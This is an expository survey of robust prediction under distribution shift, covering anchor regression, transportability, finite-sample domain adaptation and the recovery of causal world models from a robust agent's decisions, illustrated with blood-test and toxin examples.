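Anchor regression is a practical way to find the compromise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, start from the observation that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, which makes purely causal predictions too conservative. Their method needs a variable A, the anchor, that nothing else in the system affects and that records where the training data differ. It could be the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. For a linear predictor with coefficients b, write R for its error Y − bᵀX, where X now stands for all the inputs.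 Anchor regression minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\mathbb{E}[R\mid A])^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[R\mid A]^2\big]$$

The first term is the part of the error that the anchor cannot predict, and the second is the part it can. With λ = 1 they sum to the ordinary squared error, so the method is plain regression. A larger λ penalises more heavily the errors that differ systematically between hospitals.

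Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, under a linear causal model that may include hidden variables, this quantity equals the worst-case squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions that the anchor produced during training, with squared sizes up to λ times those in the training data.

Suppose half the training data come from a hospital whose machine reads 0.5 too high and half from one whose machine reads 0.5 too low. The penalised error for a weight w on Z is

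$$(1-w)^2+w^2+\frac{\lambda w^2}{4}$$

This is the earlier worst-case formula with κ² = λ/4. Setting λ = 8 protects against shifts up to κ² = 2 and gives Z a weight of 0.25. Plain regression on the same data gives Z a weight of 0.44, so pooling data from two slightly different hospitals already provides some protection.

Anchor regression has two limits in this example. The modeler has to choose λ, which means deciding how much larger future shifts may be than past ones. The training data also have to contain the kind of shift the model is meant to withstand. If the hospitals differ only in how exposed their patients are, the anchor predicts none of the error of (X + Z)/2, so anchor regression returns that average for every λ and gives no protection against a new machine.

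*Anchor regression* has an example in which the causal predictor loses although the only input is a cause. A hidden variable H raises both X and Y:

$$X=A+H+\text{noise},\qquad Y=X+2H+\text{noise}$$

Here A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the noises have variance 1. One unit of X causes one unit of Y, so the causal coefficient is 1. Plain regression gives 5/3 because X and H tend to be high together. If a shift sets A to a fixed value t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 for every t. The regression's error is about 3.22 + 0.44t², which is lower until t reaches 2. Anchor regression with λ = 5 has a coefficient of 9/7 and an error of about 4.02 + 0.08t², which is lower than the causal coefficient's error until t is about 3.5. Plain regression is unsafe here even when its inputs are restricted to causes, because the hidden variable distorts its coefficient.

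The causal coefficient is designed for shifts that act on X. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead shifted the hidden variable in a similar example, the causal coefficient did worse than plain regression and anchor regression at every shift size they plotted.

Anchor regression and causal prediction both belong to distributional robustness, the study of predictors that minimise the worst-case error over a set of distributions. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) credits this view of causality to work by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen. Methods in this field usually allow every distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. Anchor regression instead amplifies the differences found in that data, so it can allow for a large change in the blood test without allowing for equally large changes in everything else. Other robust methods, such as ridge regression, make no use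 of causes. Ridge regression penalises large coefficients, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues mention the known result that it is the best protection against independent noise in the inputs.

According to Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), earlier causal methods had guarantees for shifts of limited size only in linear settings. In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, they prove what they believe is the first such guarantee for nonlinear models. Their method first learns a representation of the data, and they test it on synthetic and single-cell data.

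### Which mechanism changed

So far the shift has acted on the blood test. Adding the same constant k to X or Y instead completely changes the ranking of the predictors. A shift in X means more exposed patients, and a shift in Y means a more severe strain of the disease, which also raises the blood test result.

| Variable shifted by k | Regression, (X + Z)/2 | Causal predictor, X | Causal model, shift known |
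|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 + k²/4 | 1 + k² | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.5 + k²/4 | 1 | 0.5 |

If only exposure changes, the regression has no regret. If the disease itself changes, the regression has less regret than the causal predictor at every k, because the blood test reflects part of the change. The causal predictor does better only when the shift acts on the test itself and is large enough.

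Transportability theory describes what an agent has to know for each kind of shift. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, represent the differences between two populations with a selection diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes that point to every mechanism that may differ. A graphical procedure can then determine, before anyone collects data, whether a causal effect measured in one population can be computed for the other, and which measurements are needed. The procedure uses the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that Bareinboim and Pearl have made the procedure complete, so that it finds a formula whenever one exists.

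*The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives an example of two populations that differ only in age. Suppose, with invented figures, that a treatment works for 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. A trial with equal numbers of each finds a success rate of 60%. In a town where 80% of patients are older, reweighting the trial results by age gives the correct figure of 48%.

In another example, the two populations have the same age distribution, but a measurement related to age works differently in each. The correct answer is to carry over the 60% unchanged, and reweighting by that measurement would introduce an error. In both examples the researcher sees different readings on an age-related variable in the two populations, and can tell which calculation is right only from the diagram.

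The agent with the blood test can face the same ambiguity. If it has a causal model and knows that the new machine has added a constant to Z, it can estimate that constant by averaging Z − X over the new patients, without knowing any patient's true severity. With m patients, its expected error on the next one is 0.5 + 1/(2m), or 0.55 for ten patients. But a more severe strain would raise Z − X by the same amount as the new machine. If the agent attributes the increase to the machine when the strain has changed, its error approaches 0.5 + k², and its regret approaches four times that of a regression that makes no correction. The agent cannot tell which change occurred from X and Z alone, however much data it has.

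The estimate also assumes that the change is a constant, and no selection diagram contains that assumption. Richens and Everitt point out that the theory determines what causal knowledge a transfer requires only when all the assumptions are about causal structure. For this reason, they could not derive their own result about robust agents directly from it.

Often the selection diagram and the source data don't determine a single answer. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to compute the range of possible answers, including the largest error that a given classifier could have in a new environment. In the blood test example, if the diagram allows any change in Z, the regression's error can be arbitrarily large, while the causal predictor's error is known to be 1. If we also assume that the change is a constant of size at most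 κ, the regression's error is between 0.5 and 0.5 + κ²/4.

### A few labelled examples from the new environment

In practice somebody can often measure the true answer for a few cases in the new environment. The alternative to a causal predictor is then to start again and train only on those cases. For the blood test, a new regression on n labelled patients has an expected error of

$$0.5\cdot\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n(n-4)}$$

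With six patients this is 1.17, and with seven it is 0.95. So seven labelled examples are enough to eliminate the causal predictor's advantage over retraining, however large the shift. If the regression also included 50 irrelevant measurements, it would take 107 examples.

The full causal model is harder to match by retraining. An agent that knows the machine has added a constant can estimate that constant from Z − Y in the labelled cases, and its expected error with n labelled patients is 0.5 + 1/(4n). With one labelled patient the error is 0.75, and retraining from scratch needs ten patients to do as well.

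*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives general bounds for linear regression. The learner has many examples from the old environment, a few labelled examples from the new one, and a list of candidate sets of predictors, at least one of which may be invariant. It fits one model per set on the old data, then splits the new examples in half. It trains a fresh model on the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from that model's. If no candidate survives, it uses the fresh model. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the surviving candidates into a weighted average, removes those too far from the average, and repeats the averaging and removal.

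With n_P old examples, n_Q new ones and d predictors, the procedure's regret relative to the best linear predictor satisfies, with probability at least 1 − α,

$$\delta\le\min\left\{C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\alpha)}{n_Q},\;\;e^*+\Delta_{\max}+3r(n_P)\right\}$$

where C is a constant. The first entry is the guarantee for retraining on the new examples alone. In the second, e* is the regret of the best candidate, Δ_max is the largest gap between the best candidate and one that the procedure cannot yet rule out, and r(n_P) is an error that vanishes as the old data grow. The theorem also requires a minimum number of new examples, roughly proportional to d.

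By this bound, retraining matches an invariant predictor of regret e* once the number of labelled examples, n_Q, reaches d/e*, up to constants. In a problem with hundreds of variables, an invariant predictor with a regret of 0.01 can therefore remain useful until many labelled examples are available, while in a small problem retraining needs only a few to match one with a regret of 0.5.

Before that point, the learner must still find out which candidate is good. Kostin and colleagues prove that if two candidates differ in regret by Δ, no method can reliably exploit the better one with fewer than about 1/Δ new examples. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require about 1/Δ². When Δ is small, choosing the worse candidate adds little regret. The difficult cases are those where the gap is large enough to matter but there are too few new examples to detect it.

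Their simulated example resembles the blood test, with two causes X₁ and X₂ of the target and two effects X₃ and X₄. A shift of size t moves both causes and X₃ but does not change the mechanism of X₄. Using the causes alone gives an error of 1 for every t, and adding X₄ lowers this to 1/2 for every t. Using all four variables gives 1/3 + t²/9, the lowest error of the three until t is about 1.22. The causal predictor is never the best choice here, because the causes and X₄ together also form an invariant set and contain more information.

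A model that uses only some of the causes does even worse. If the old data come from two sources that differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction identifies only X₁ as a cause. A predictor based on X₁ alone has an error of 2 + t², since it misses the shift in X₂. Invariant risk minimisation trains for features whose relation to the target is constant across environments. In this example, it gives the same model as pooling all the data.

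Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure 3,000 times on this case, with four and with eight new examples. It chose the model with all the variables for small shifts and the best invariant model for large ones. At intermediate shifts, four examples were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and the procedure's error rose above the invariant model's. Using eight examples reduced this problem considerably.

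Knowing the causal graph and which mechanisms will shift does not always shorten the list of candidate sets of variables. In one constructed case, the target has d effects, all of which may shift, and each of the 2^d sets is the best choice for some shift. In another, only one variable can shift, but more than half of the sets must stay on the list. The agent also needs to know how the mechanisms will shift, or to have labelled examples that reveal this.

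Experiments on real data give partial support. In one, Kostin and colleagues used a light tunnel, a physical device with a coloured lamp, polarisers and sensors whose causal structure is known from its construction. They trained on three environments with 10,000 samples each, then tested on a strong intervention absent from the training data. The model trained on all the old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Their own procedure had a low error with few new examples. In a second test, on images from inside the tunnel, several methods used new examples, but only theirs successfully moved from the best old model to the retrained one as the number of examples grew. Picking the candidate with the lowest error did worse than retraining at some sample sizes. The procedure's two tuning constants came from a rule of thumb that does not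 guarantee the theorem's conditions, so these results support the method more than the bound.

Their third experiment used the activity of ten genes in human cells, with a different gene suppressed in each environment. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of predictors, probably because many genes were unmeasured and the relationships may not be linear. The researchers therefore used all 512 possible sets as candidates, so the procedure had no causal knowledge to exploit.

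## Recovering a causal model from a robust agent's decisions

Suppose an observer can change an agent's environment and watch what the agent decides after each change, but cannot look inside the agent or measure the environment's variables. If the agent always decides optimally, the observer can work out the causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent decides almost optimally, the observer gets an approximate model. Richens and Everitt proved both results with a procedure in which the observer finds the conditions where the agent switches from one decision to another, then uses them to calculate the probabilities in the environment.

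### What the theorems state

Theorem 1 is about an agent that has zero regret after every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. The agent knows which interventions are in the mixture and how likely each one is, but not which one is drawn. An observer who knows the agent's policy for every mixture can identify the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect utility. The observer must also know the list of variables, the utility function and which variables the agent sees. As Ceriscioli and Mohan point out, traditional causal discovery algorithms cannot solve this problem because they need data on the variables themselves.

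The theorem has three conditions. One is that the task must be unmediated, as diagnosis is, though *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. Another is what Richens and Everitt call domain dependence, which means that the optimal policy changes with the distribution of the environment's variables. This rules out tasks in which one decision is best whatever the state of the environment, because an agent could make that decision every time and have no regret without knowing anything about the environment.

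The last condition is that the theorem holds for "almost all" values of the probabilities and utilities. Drawing these numbers at random from any smooth distribution would produce an exception with probability zero. An exception occurs, for example, if sunshine makes every patient feel better by the same amount whatever the doctor prescribes. Sunshine then affects utility but never which decision is best, so an observer can't learn from the doctor's decisions how often the sun shines.

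Theorem 2 relaxes the zero-regret assumption to regret of at most δ after every mixture. The observer can then construct an approximate causal model. The bound on its error ε is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly with δ while δ is small. The model's graph can omit weak links but contains no false ones.

An agent's decisions contain a surprising amount of information. To choose well, the agent only needs to know which decision has the highest expected utility, but the model recovered from its decisions also covers how variables the agent never sees affect one another.

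### From a switch to a probability

An example with invented numbers shows how the procedure works. An agent decides whether to treat a patient (decision 1) or not (decision 0). Y is 1 if the patient has a disease and 0 otherwise. X is 1 if the patient has been exposed to a toxin, which may or may not cause the disease. The agent sees neither variable.

The utility gap is the utility of decision 0 minus the utility of decision 1. It is 0.6 for a patient without the disease, because treatment has side effects, and −0.4 for a patient with the disease. The observer knows these two figures but doesn't know how common the disease is or whether the toxin causes it. In fact, 70% of unexposed patients don't have the disease.

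The observer begins by preventing all exposure, do(X = 0). The expected utility gap is

$$0.7\times 0.6-0.3\times 0.4=0.30$$

so the agent leaves patients untreated. From this the observer learns only that the gap is positive, which means that more than 40% of unexposed patients are free of the disease.

To find the size of the gap, the observer needs something to compare it with. The intervention do(X = 0, Y = 1) gives everybody the disease, so the observer knows from the utility function that the gap there is −0.4 and that the agent will treat. The observer now applies do(X = 0) with probability q and do(X = 0, Y = 1) with probability 1 − q. The expected gap in this mixture is

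$$0.30q-0.4(1-q)=0.7q-0.4$$

which is negative for small q and positive for large q. The agent treats patients until q reaches 4/7, or about 0.571, and leaves them untreated above that.

The observer doesn't know the figure of 0.30, so write Q for it. At the switch, the two parts of the mixture cancel:

$$Qq=0.4(1-q)\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=0.4\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)$$

Putting in q = 4/7 gives Q = 0.30. The gap is also an average over patients with and without the disease, so if P is the probability that Y = 0,

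$$Q=0.6P-0.4(1-P)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=Q+0.4=0.70$$

and the observer has recovered the true probability.

With different stakes, the agent would switch at a different point, but the observer would recover the same probability. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, the utility is 1 if the decision matches a hidden variable and 0 otherwise. The hidden variable again has a 0.7 probability of being 0. The agent switches at 5/7 instead of 4/7, and the calculation again gives 0.7.

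To locate the switch, Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counts how often the agent makes the decision that is best under the comparison intervention. In the example, this is the fraction of draws in which the agent treats. With 1,000 draws, the fraction has a standard error of about 0.016, which leads to an error of about 0.02 in the probability. An observer who can choose q could instead repeatedly halve the interval that contains the switch, which would locate it to within 0.001 after ten decisions.

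The method also works when the agent has more than two decisions. The expected utility of each decision is a straight line in q, and an optimal agent always picks the decision with the highest expected utility, so once it abandons a decision as q rises, it never returns to it. The observer finds the value of q at which the agent abandons the decision that was best under the comparison intervention, and calculates the utility gap between that decision and the one that replaces it. A suitable comparison always exists because domain dependence guarantees that for any decision, another is better in some state of the environment.

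### Finding out what causes what

To find out whether the toxin causes the disease, the observer repeats the calculation with everybody exposed. Suppose that only 20% of exposed patients are free of the disease. The expected gap under do(X = 1) is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.20, so the agent treats. The comparison therefore has to be an intervention under which leaving patients untreated is better, such as do(X = 1, Y = 0), with a gap of 0.6. The agent switches when

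$$-0.20q+0.6(1-q)=0$$

which is at q = 0.75. From this the observer calculates a gap of −0.20 and a probability of 0.20. The probability of being free of the disease fell from 0.70 to 0.20 when the observer changed only X, so X causes Y.

With more variables, the observer fixes every variable except Y, then changes one of them at a time. If the probability of Y changes, the changed variable is a direct cause, because the others stay fixed and it cannot be acting through them. For an optimal agent, a variable that never changes the probability is not a direct cause. This inference would fail only if different influences cancelled exactly, which the "almost all" condition excludes.

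For each variable, this part of the procedure as written goes through every possible setting of all the others. In an environment with 20 yes/no variables, that means 524,288 settings for a single variable. Ceriscioli and Mohan's version of the algorithm accepts prior knowledge about the causes of some variables, which reduces the number of settings to check. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the information, but extracting it from an agent in a large environment may be impractical.

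### Working up the graph

The observer still doesn't know how common exposure is. X does not appear in the utility function, so the observer has to infer the probability of exposure from X's effect on Y. The previous steps gave an expected gap of 0.30 for unexposed patients and −0.20 for exposed ones. If 60% of patients are unexposed, the expected gap with no intervention is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.10.

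The observer mixes no intervention, with weight q, and do(X = 0, Y = 1), with weight 1 − q. The agent switches at q = 0.8, so the gap is 0.4 × (1/0.8 − 1) = 0.10. The probability of being unexposed is therefore

$$P(X=0)=\frac{0.10-(-0.20)}{0.30-(-0.20)}=0.60$$

The proof of Theorem 1 repeats this step all the way up the graph. Take a chain of causes that runs from a variable C_k down through C_{k−1} and so on to C_1, which directly affects utility. Suppose the observer has already found the probabilities for every variable below C_k. The observer fixes all the variables outside the chain and hides the agent's inputs, so that the agent has to decide from the description of the shift alone. (The theorems count hiding an input as one of the shifts that the agent must handle.) Write β(c) for the expected utility gap when C_k has the value c, which the observer can compute from the probabilities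 lower down. If C_k has two values, c′ and c″, then

$$P(c'\mid \mathrm{pa}_k)=\frac{Q_k-\beta(c'')}{\beta(c')-\beta(c'')}$$

where Q_k is the gap that the observer calculates from the agent's switch.

If C_k has more than two values, this equation has too many unknowns. Richens and Everitt solve this with a local intervention that leaves one value unchanged and sets all the others to a single value. For example, to find the probability that a patient's blood pressure is low, the observer leaves low blood pressure unchanged and sets every other level to high. The observer then repeats this for each remaining value. Hard interventions would not be enough, since fixing blood pressure at one level would erase the information about how often it is low.

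Some variables affect utility only through the agent's decision. Suppose 80% of patients with the disease have a rash, which the agent can sometimes see. The rash is harmless, so it matters only as evidence. The observer hid it from the agent in the earlier steps, but now lets the agent see it and mixes two interventions: do(X = 0, Y = 1) with weight q, and do(X = 0, Y = 0, rash = yes), which gives a healthy patient a rash, with weight 1 − q.

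An agent that sees a rash has to work out which of the two interventions probably took place. The second always produces a rash, but the first does so only 80% of the time, so the agent should give the first less weight than q alone would suggest. It switches between leaving the patient untreated and treating them when

$$q\times 0.8\times 0.4=(1-q)\times 0.6$$

which is at q ≈ 0.652. If the disease always caused a rash, the agent would switch at 0.6. The observer can therefore use the switch to calculate how often the disease causes a rash, and can then move up to the rash's other causes in the same way as before.

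By the end, the observer has every probability in the causal model and can compute the best policy for a different goal that depends on the same variables. In the example, the agent only decided whether to treat the disease, but the observer could use its decisions to plan a programme to reduce exposure to the toxin.

### What a little regret does to the model

Now suppose the agent's regret can be as high as δ = 0.03. The agent may then make the worse decision whenever the expected gap is within 0.03 of zero. For the first mixture, where the gap is 0.7q − 0.4, this means that the switch can fall anywhere from 0.529 to 0.614. The observer's estimate of the probability that an unexposed patient is free of the disease can therefore be anything from 0.651 to 0.757. The same calculation for the other two probabilities gives these ranges:

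| Probability | True value | Switch, optimal agent | Possible estimates, δ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease if unexposed | 0.70 | 0.571 | 0.651 to 0.757 |
| No disease if exposed | 0.20 | 0.750 | 0.158 to 0.238 |
| No exposure | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.438 to 0.776 |

The observer also needs to know how far to trust an estimate without knowing the true value. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the website LessWrong, derives a simple limit for this. If the agent switches at q̃, the observer's estimate of the utility gap is off by at most δ/q̃. For a switch at 4/7, that is 0.0525. Richens and Everitt express the limit in terms of the true gap Q and the known gap Δ₀ under the comparison intervention. When δ is small, the error is at most about

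$$\delta\left(1+\frac{|Q|}{\Delta_0}\right)$$

In the example this is 0.03 × (1 + 0.30/0.40), which is again 0.0525. In the formula, a larger Δ₀ makes the error smaller, so an observer with several possible comparisons should choose one with high stakes.

These limits assume that the agent does not randomise. An agent that makes the worse decision 10% of the time when the gap is 0.30 has a regret of only 0.03, even though its mistakes can be far from the switch. *Proof Explained* lists this assumption as one of three that the proof of Theorem 2 uses but does not state.

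The observer can still tell that the toxin causes the disease, because the first two ranges in the table are far apart. But the observer could miss a weaker link. Suppose exposure lowered the probability of being free of the disease only from 0.70 to 0.66. An agent that switched at q = 0.6 in both cases would have a regret of at most 0.02 in any of these mixtures, and its decisions would be the same as if the toxin had no effect.

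Richens and Everitt draw an arrow only if the ranges around the two estimates do not overlap, so the recovered graph contains no false arrows. The observer can miss a link only if its effect is of order δ for every setting of the other causes, so a toxin that is dangerous only to smokers would still show up when the observer looks at smokers.

"Of order δ" can mean several times δ. In the example, each estimate can be off by about 0.05, and the observer must allow for a further error of about 0.05 around each one. In the worst case, the observer can be certain of the arrow only if exposure lowers the probability from 0.70 to below about 0.52, an effect six times δ.

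### The constant in the linear bound

The last row of the table has a much wider range than the others for two reasons. The observer used the first two estimates to calculate the third, so their errors carry over. Any error in the expected utility gap is also divided by the denominator β(c′) − β(c″), which measures how much a variable moves that gap. The denominator is 1.0 for the disease, so an error in the gap becomes an equal error in the probability. For exposure it is 0.5, so the error doubles. If a variable moves the gap by only 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the gap becomes an error of 0.5 in the probability, which makes the estimate almost uninformative.

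The denominator tends to shrink further up a chain of causes. Suppose each variable in a chain changes the probability of the next one by 1/2, and the last variable moves the utility gap by 1. A variable four links above the last one moves the gap by only 1/16, so an error of 0.05 in the gap becomes an error of 0.8 in the probability, even if the observer knows all the lower links exactly.

Theorem 2 still holds in such an environment. The error grows linearly for small δ, but the theorem does not limit the rate, and its "almost all" condition excludes only denominators that are exactly zero. Richens and Everitt define small regret as δ much less than the expected utility of the optimal policy, but for the error to be small, δ must also be small compared with these denominators. Their Theorem 3, which goes from model error to regret, also has an unspecified constant.

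The errors are largest for the variables that matter least to the agent's own goal, which limits what the observer can use the recovered model for. Suppose the observer uses the model from the example to guess whether a patient was exposed. 60% of patients were not, so the best guess is "unexposed". If the model's estimate of that share is 0.438, at the bottom of the range, the observer guesses "exposed" and is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. The observer's regret is then 0.20, although the agent's regret at its own task was at most 0.03.

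### A test on simulated agents

Richens and Everitt tested a simplified version of the procedure on 1,000 environments. Each had a yes/no decision and two yes/no variables, X and Y, that the agent could not see. They drew the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. The utility depended on both variables, so the observer could fix either one to learn about the other.

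The motivating example for this setup is a doctor who prescribes pain relief to patients with two diseases. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments exist for both. By curing one disease throughout the population and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change, an observer could learn how common the diseases are and which one causes the other.

To simulate an agent with some regret, Richens and Everitt calculated the optimal decision for each mixture. If the worse decision was also within the regret bound, the agent picked between the two at random. They measured the bound as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. When the bound was 30% of this difference, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The error rate appeared to grow less than proportionally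 with the regret.

These results are better than the worst-case analysis suggests, probably partly because of how the simulated agent makes mistakes. In the toxin example with δ = 0.03, an agent that picks at random whenever the gap is within 0.03 of zero will treat in about half of the draws between 0.529 and 0.614. The observer estimates the switch from the fraction of all draws in which the agent treats, which averages 0.571, the correct value. The agent's mistakes on either side of the switch cancel out as long as the range in which it picks at random stays between 0 and 1. A real agent's mistakes might all go in one direction. An agent that treats whenever it is in doubt would always switch at 0.614, and more draws would not correct the estimate.

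The test was also easy because the procedure only had to choose between two graphs, X → Y and Y → X, and never had to determine whether a link existed. With only two variables, there was also no long chain along which errors could grow. In a few runs, sampling errors produced impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, and Richens and Everitt replaced the output of these runs with a random guess. The simulation shows that an observer can recover causal direction from an agent with quite high regret if the agent's errors are random and the environment is very small.

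### What an agent's training data must contain

Theorem 1 implies that if a learning algorithm takes in data and returns an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, an observer can recover the causal model from those policies. The policies depend only on the data and the algorithm's built-in assumptions, so together these must already have been enough to determine the causal model. Richens and Everitt describe this as a hidden causal discovery problem inside transfer learning, the study of how to apply what a system has learned in one environment to another.

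For example, suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from records of who had the disease and who had a fever. The disease causes the fever, but the records also fit a model in which the fever causes the disease. However many records the program has, it cannot guarantee optimal diagnoses after every known shift unless it makes assumptions that determine which causes the other.

Even unlabelled data from the new environment can help identify the direction of causation. Suppose the disease becomes more common and the program's new data show only that more patients have a fever. This is evidence that the disease causes the fever, because if the fever caused the disease, a change in the disease alone would not have changed the number of fevers. The inference depends on knowing that the shift acted on the disease.

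The earlier causal hierarchy theorem shows that observational data are almost never sufficient to determine the effects of all interventions, whereas Theorem 1 shows that an agent's optimal decisions under interventions almost always are. Richens and Everitt stress that neither result implies the other. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what a learner can infer from observational data without further assumptions, while Theorem 1 allows the agent to use any data, including the results of its own experiments, and any assumptions to generalise.

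## What the recovery theorem assumes and what it shows about the agent

Theorems 1 and 2 apply only to an agent that does well after every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it never sees. Richens and Everitt compare this requirement with what people expect of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients first. The comparison is fair, but a doctor meets only a limited number of such changes, while the theorems require the agent to do well after all of them.

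### Fewer shifts

In the toxin example, suppose the agent handles interventions on the disease but not on exposure. The observer can still mix no intervention with do(Y = 1) and calculate that half of all patients are healthy. That figure is consistent with both a harmless toxin and a dangerous one, because the observer can't separate exposed from unexposed patients. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much.

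The theorem also depends on mixtures of interventions. X and Y each have four local interventions (leave the variable alone, fix it at 0, fix it at 1, or swap the two values), which makes 16 combinations. An agent that thinks 65% of unexposed patients are healthy, when the truth is 70%, and is right about everything else, still makes an optimal decision after all 16. Only a mixture close to the point where the agent switches decisions exposes the error. A wrong decision there loses almost no reward, so an agent that learned from rewards would have had little reason to correct its belief.

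### Hidden inputs and known goals

Hiding an input from the agent counts as a shift in the theorems, although it doesn't fit the definition of a local intervention. A local intervention could change a patient's blood pressure, but covering the monitor only changes what the doctor sees. The proof needs hidden inputs because a visible one can remove the switch in the agent's decision that the observer is looking for. If the agent could see that a patient had the disease, it would treat that patient whatever the mixture, so its decision would reveal nothing about how common the disease is. The theorems therefore don't apply to a system that copes with every change in its environment but needs all its usual inputs to do so.

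The observer also has to know the agent's utility function. In the toxin example, treating a healthy patient reduces utility by 0.6 and leaving an ill one untreated reduces it by 0.4. An observer who wrongly assumed that both mistakes were equally bad would calculate from the switch at 4/7 that 87.5% of unexposed patients are healthy, instead of 70%. For exposed patients, the answer would be 33% instead of 20%. Despite these errors, the observer would still conclude correctly that the toxin causes the disease.

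This assumption is weaker than it looks when the agent is optimal and has only two decisions. The observer can mix do(Y = 0), with probability q, and do(Y = 1), with probability 1 − q, so that the only uncertainty about the environment is which intervention is drawn. If the agent switches decisions at q = 0.4, then a wrong decision when Y = 0 loses 1.5 times as much utility as a wrong decision when Y = 1. The observer needs only this ratio, not the utilities themselves. The observer must still know which variables matter to the agent and, if the agent has some regret, how large that regret is compared with the stakes.

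### An agent that doesn't know what changed

In both theorems, the agent is told which mixture applies. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result more general, because known shifts are the easier case. An agent that meets a regret bound without a description of the shift could also meet it with one, by ignoring the description, so the theorems would apply to that agent too. They would also apply to an agent that guesses the shift from its observations and acts on the guess, as long as it meets the bound.

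The argument is valid, but its premise fails for small regret. The agent in the toxin example sees neither variable. If nobody tells it about the shift, it must act the same way after do(Y = 0), when treating a patient gives a regret of 0.6, and after do(Y = 1), when not treating gives a regret of 0.4. It minimizes its worst-case regret by treating with probability 0.4, which gives a regret of 0.24 in both cases. With δ = 0.24, the observer's estimate of the share of unexposed patients who are healthy could be anything from 0.44 to 1.

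The same problem arises in every task that the theorems cover. Since hiding all the inputs counts as a shift, an uninformed agent must sometimes use one fixed policy whatever has happened to the environment. Domain dependence implies that no decision is best in every state, so any fixed policy has some regret after some intervention. Each task therefore has a level of δ below which no uninformed agent can meet the bound, and below that level the extension to unknown shifts covers no agents.

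Observations help if the agent keeps them, but they may not be enough. In the blood test example, a new machine and a more severe strain of a disease can produce identical data while requiring different predictions. No regret bound can hold for both changes unless something else distinguishes them. The theorems are therefore best read as results about agents that are told what has changed, such as a doctor who has read the notes on a new ward. A robot with a worn wheel usually doesn't receive this information.

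### A list instead of a model

When Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent "has learned" a causal model, they mean only that its policy is informationally equivalent to one. The extraction procedure makes this claim concrete, and they conclude that robust control requires understanding, in the sense of learning a causal model.

A simple agent shows how little this may involve. The toxin agent's expected utility gap in any mixture is a weighted average of its gaps under the 16 combinations of interventions. Suppose the agent stores these 16 gaps in a list. When told a mixture, it averages them with the stated weights and treats the patient if the result is negative. This agent has zero regret after every mixture, so an observer can recover the whole causal model from its decisions. Yet the list has no entry for how common exposure is or how the toxin affects the disease.

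If the agent's goal changes from treating patients to reducing exposure, the list no longer helps it, even though an observer could use the recovered model to plan for the new goal. Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models might explain how general competence can arise from narrow training, since a causal model supports planning for any goal over the same variables. That explanation requires the agent itself to have the model in a form it can use, but Theorems 1 and 2 show only that an observer can obtain one.

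The best reason to doubt that a real agent would use a list is its size. With 20 yes/no variables, the list needs about a trillion entries, one for each combination of local interventions. A causal model in which each variable has at most two parents needs at most 80 probabilities. An agent with limited memory has to compress the list, and a causal model is an obvious way to do it. But this argument assumes limited memory, which the theorems do not assume, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of compression.

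The recovered model also depends on the observer, who supplies the list of variables. An observer who recorded exposure as a dose, rather than as a yes or no, would recover a different model from the same agent. Both models could be accurate, so neither can simply be the agent's own way of dividing the world into variables.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that successful control requires a model is much older than this literature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anyone who designs a regulator must make a model, and that the brain must work by forming models of its environment. Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise, causal version of this theorem.

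In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses the usual example of a thermostat, where S is the weather, R is the heater setting and Z is the room temperature. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how much the outcome varies, as low as possible.

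The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never randomises between different outcomes. If the thermostat chooses at random between two settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather, shifting probability towards the temperature that is more common overall makes the distribution of temperatures more uneven, which lowers its entropy. If the regulator randomises between settings that lead to the same outcome, it can use just one of them without changing the entropy. The resulting regulator takes one action for each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

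That is a very weak sense of "model". In a sealed cellar whose temperature never changes, a heater that is always off is an optimal regulator. Its setting is a constant function of the weather, so by this definition the heater is a model of the weather. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. A comment on a later post about the theorem quotes the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper because its notation was nonstandard and its hypotheses were unclear.

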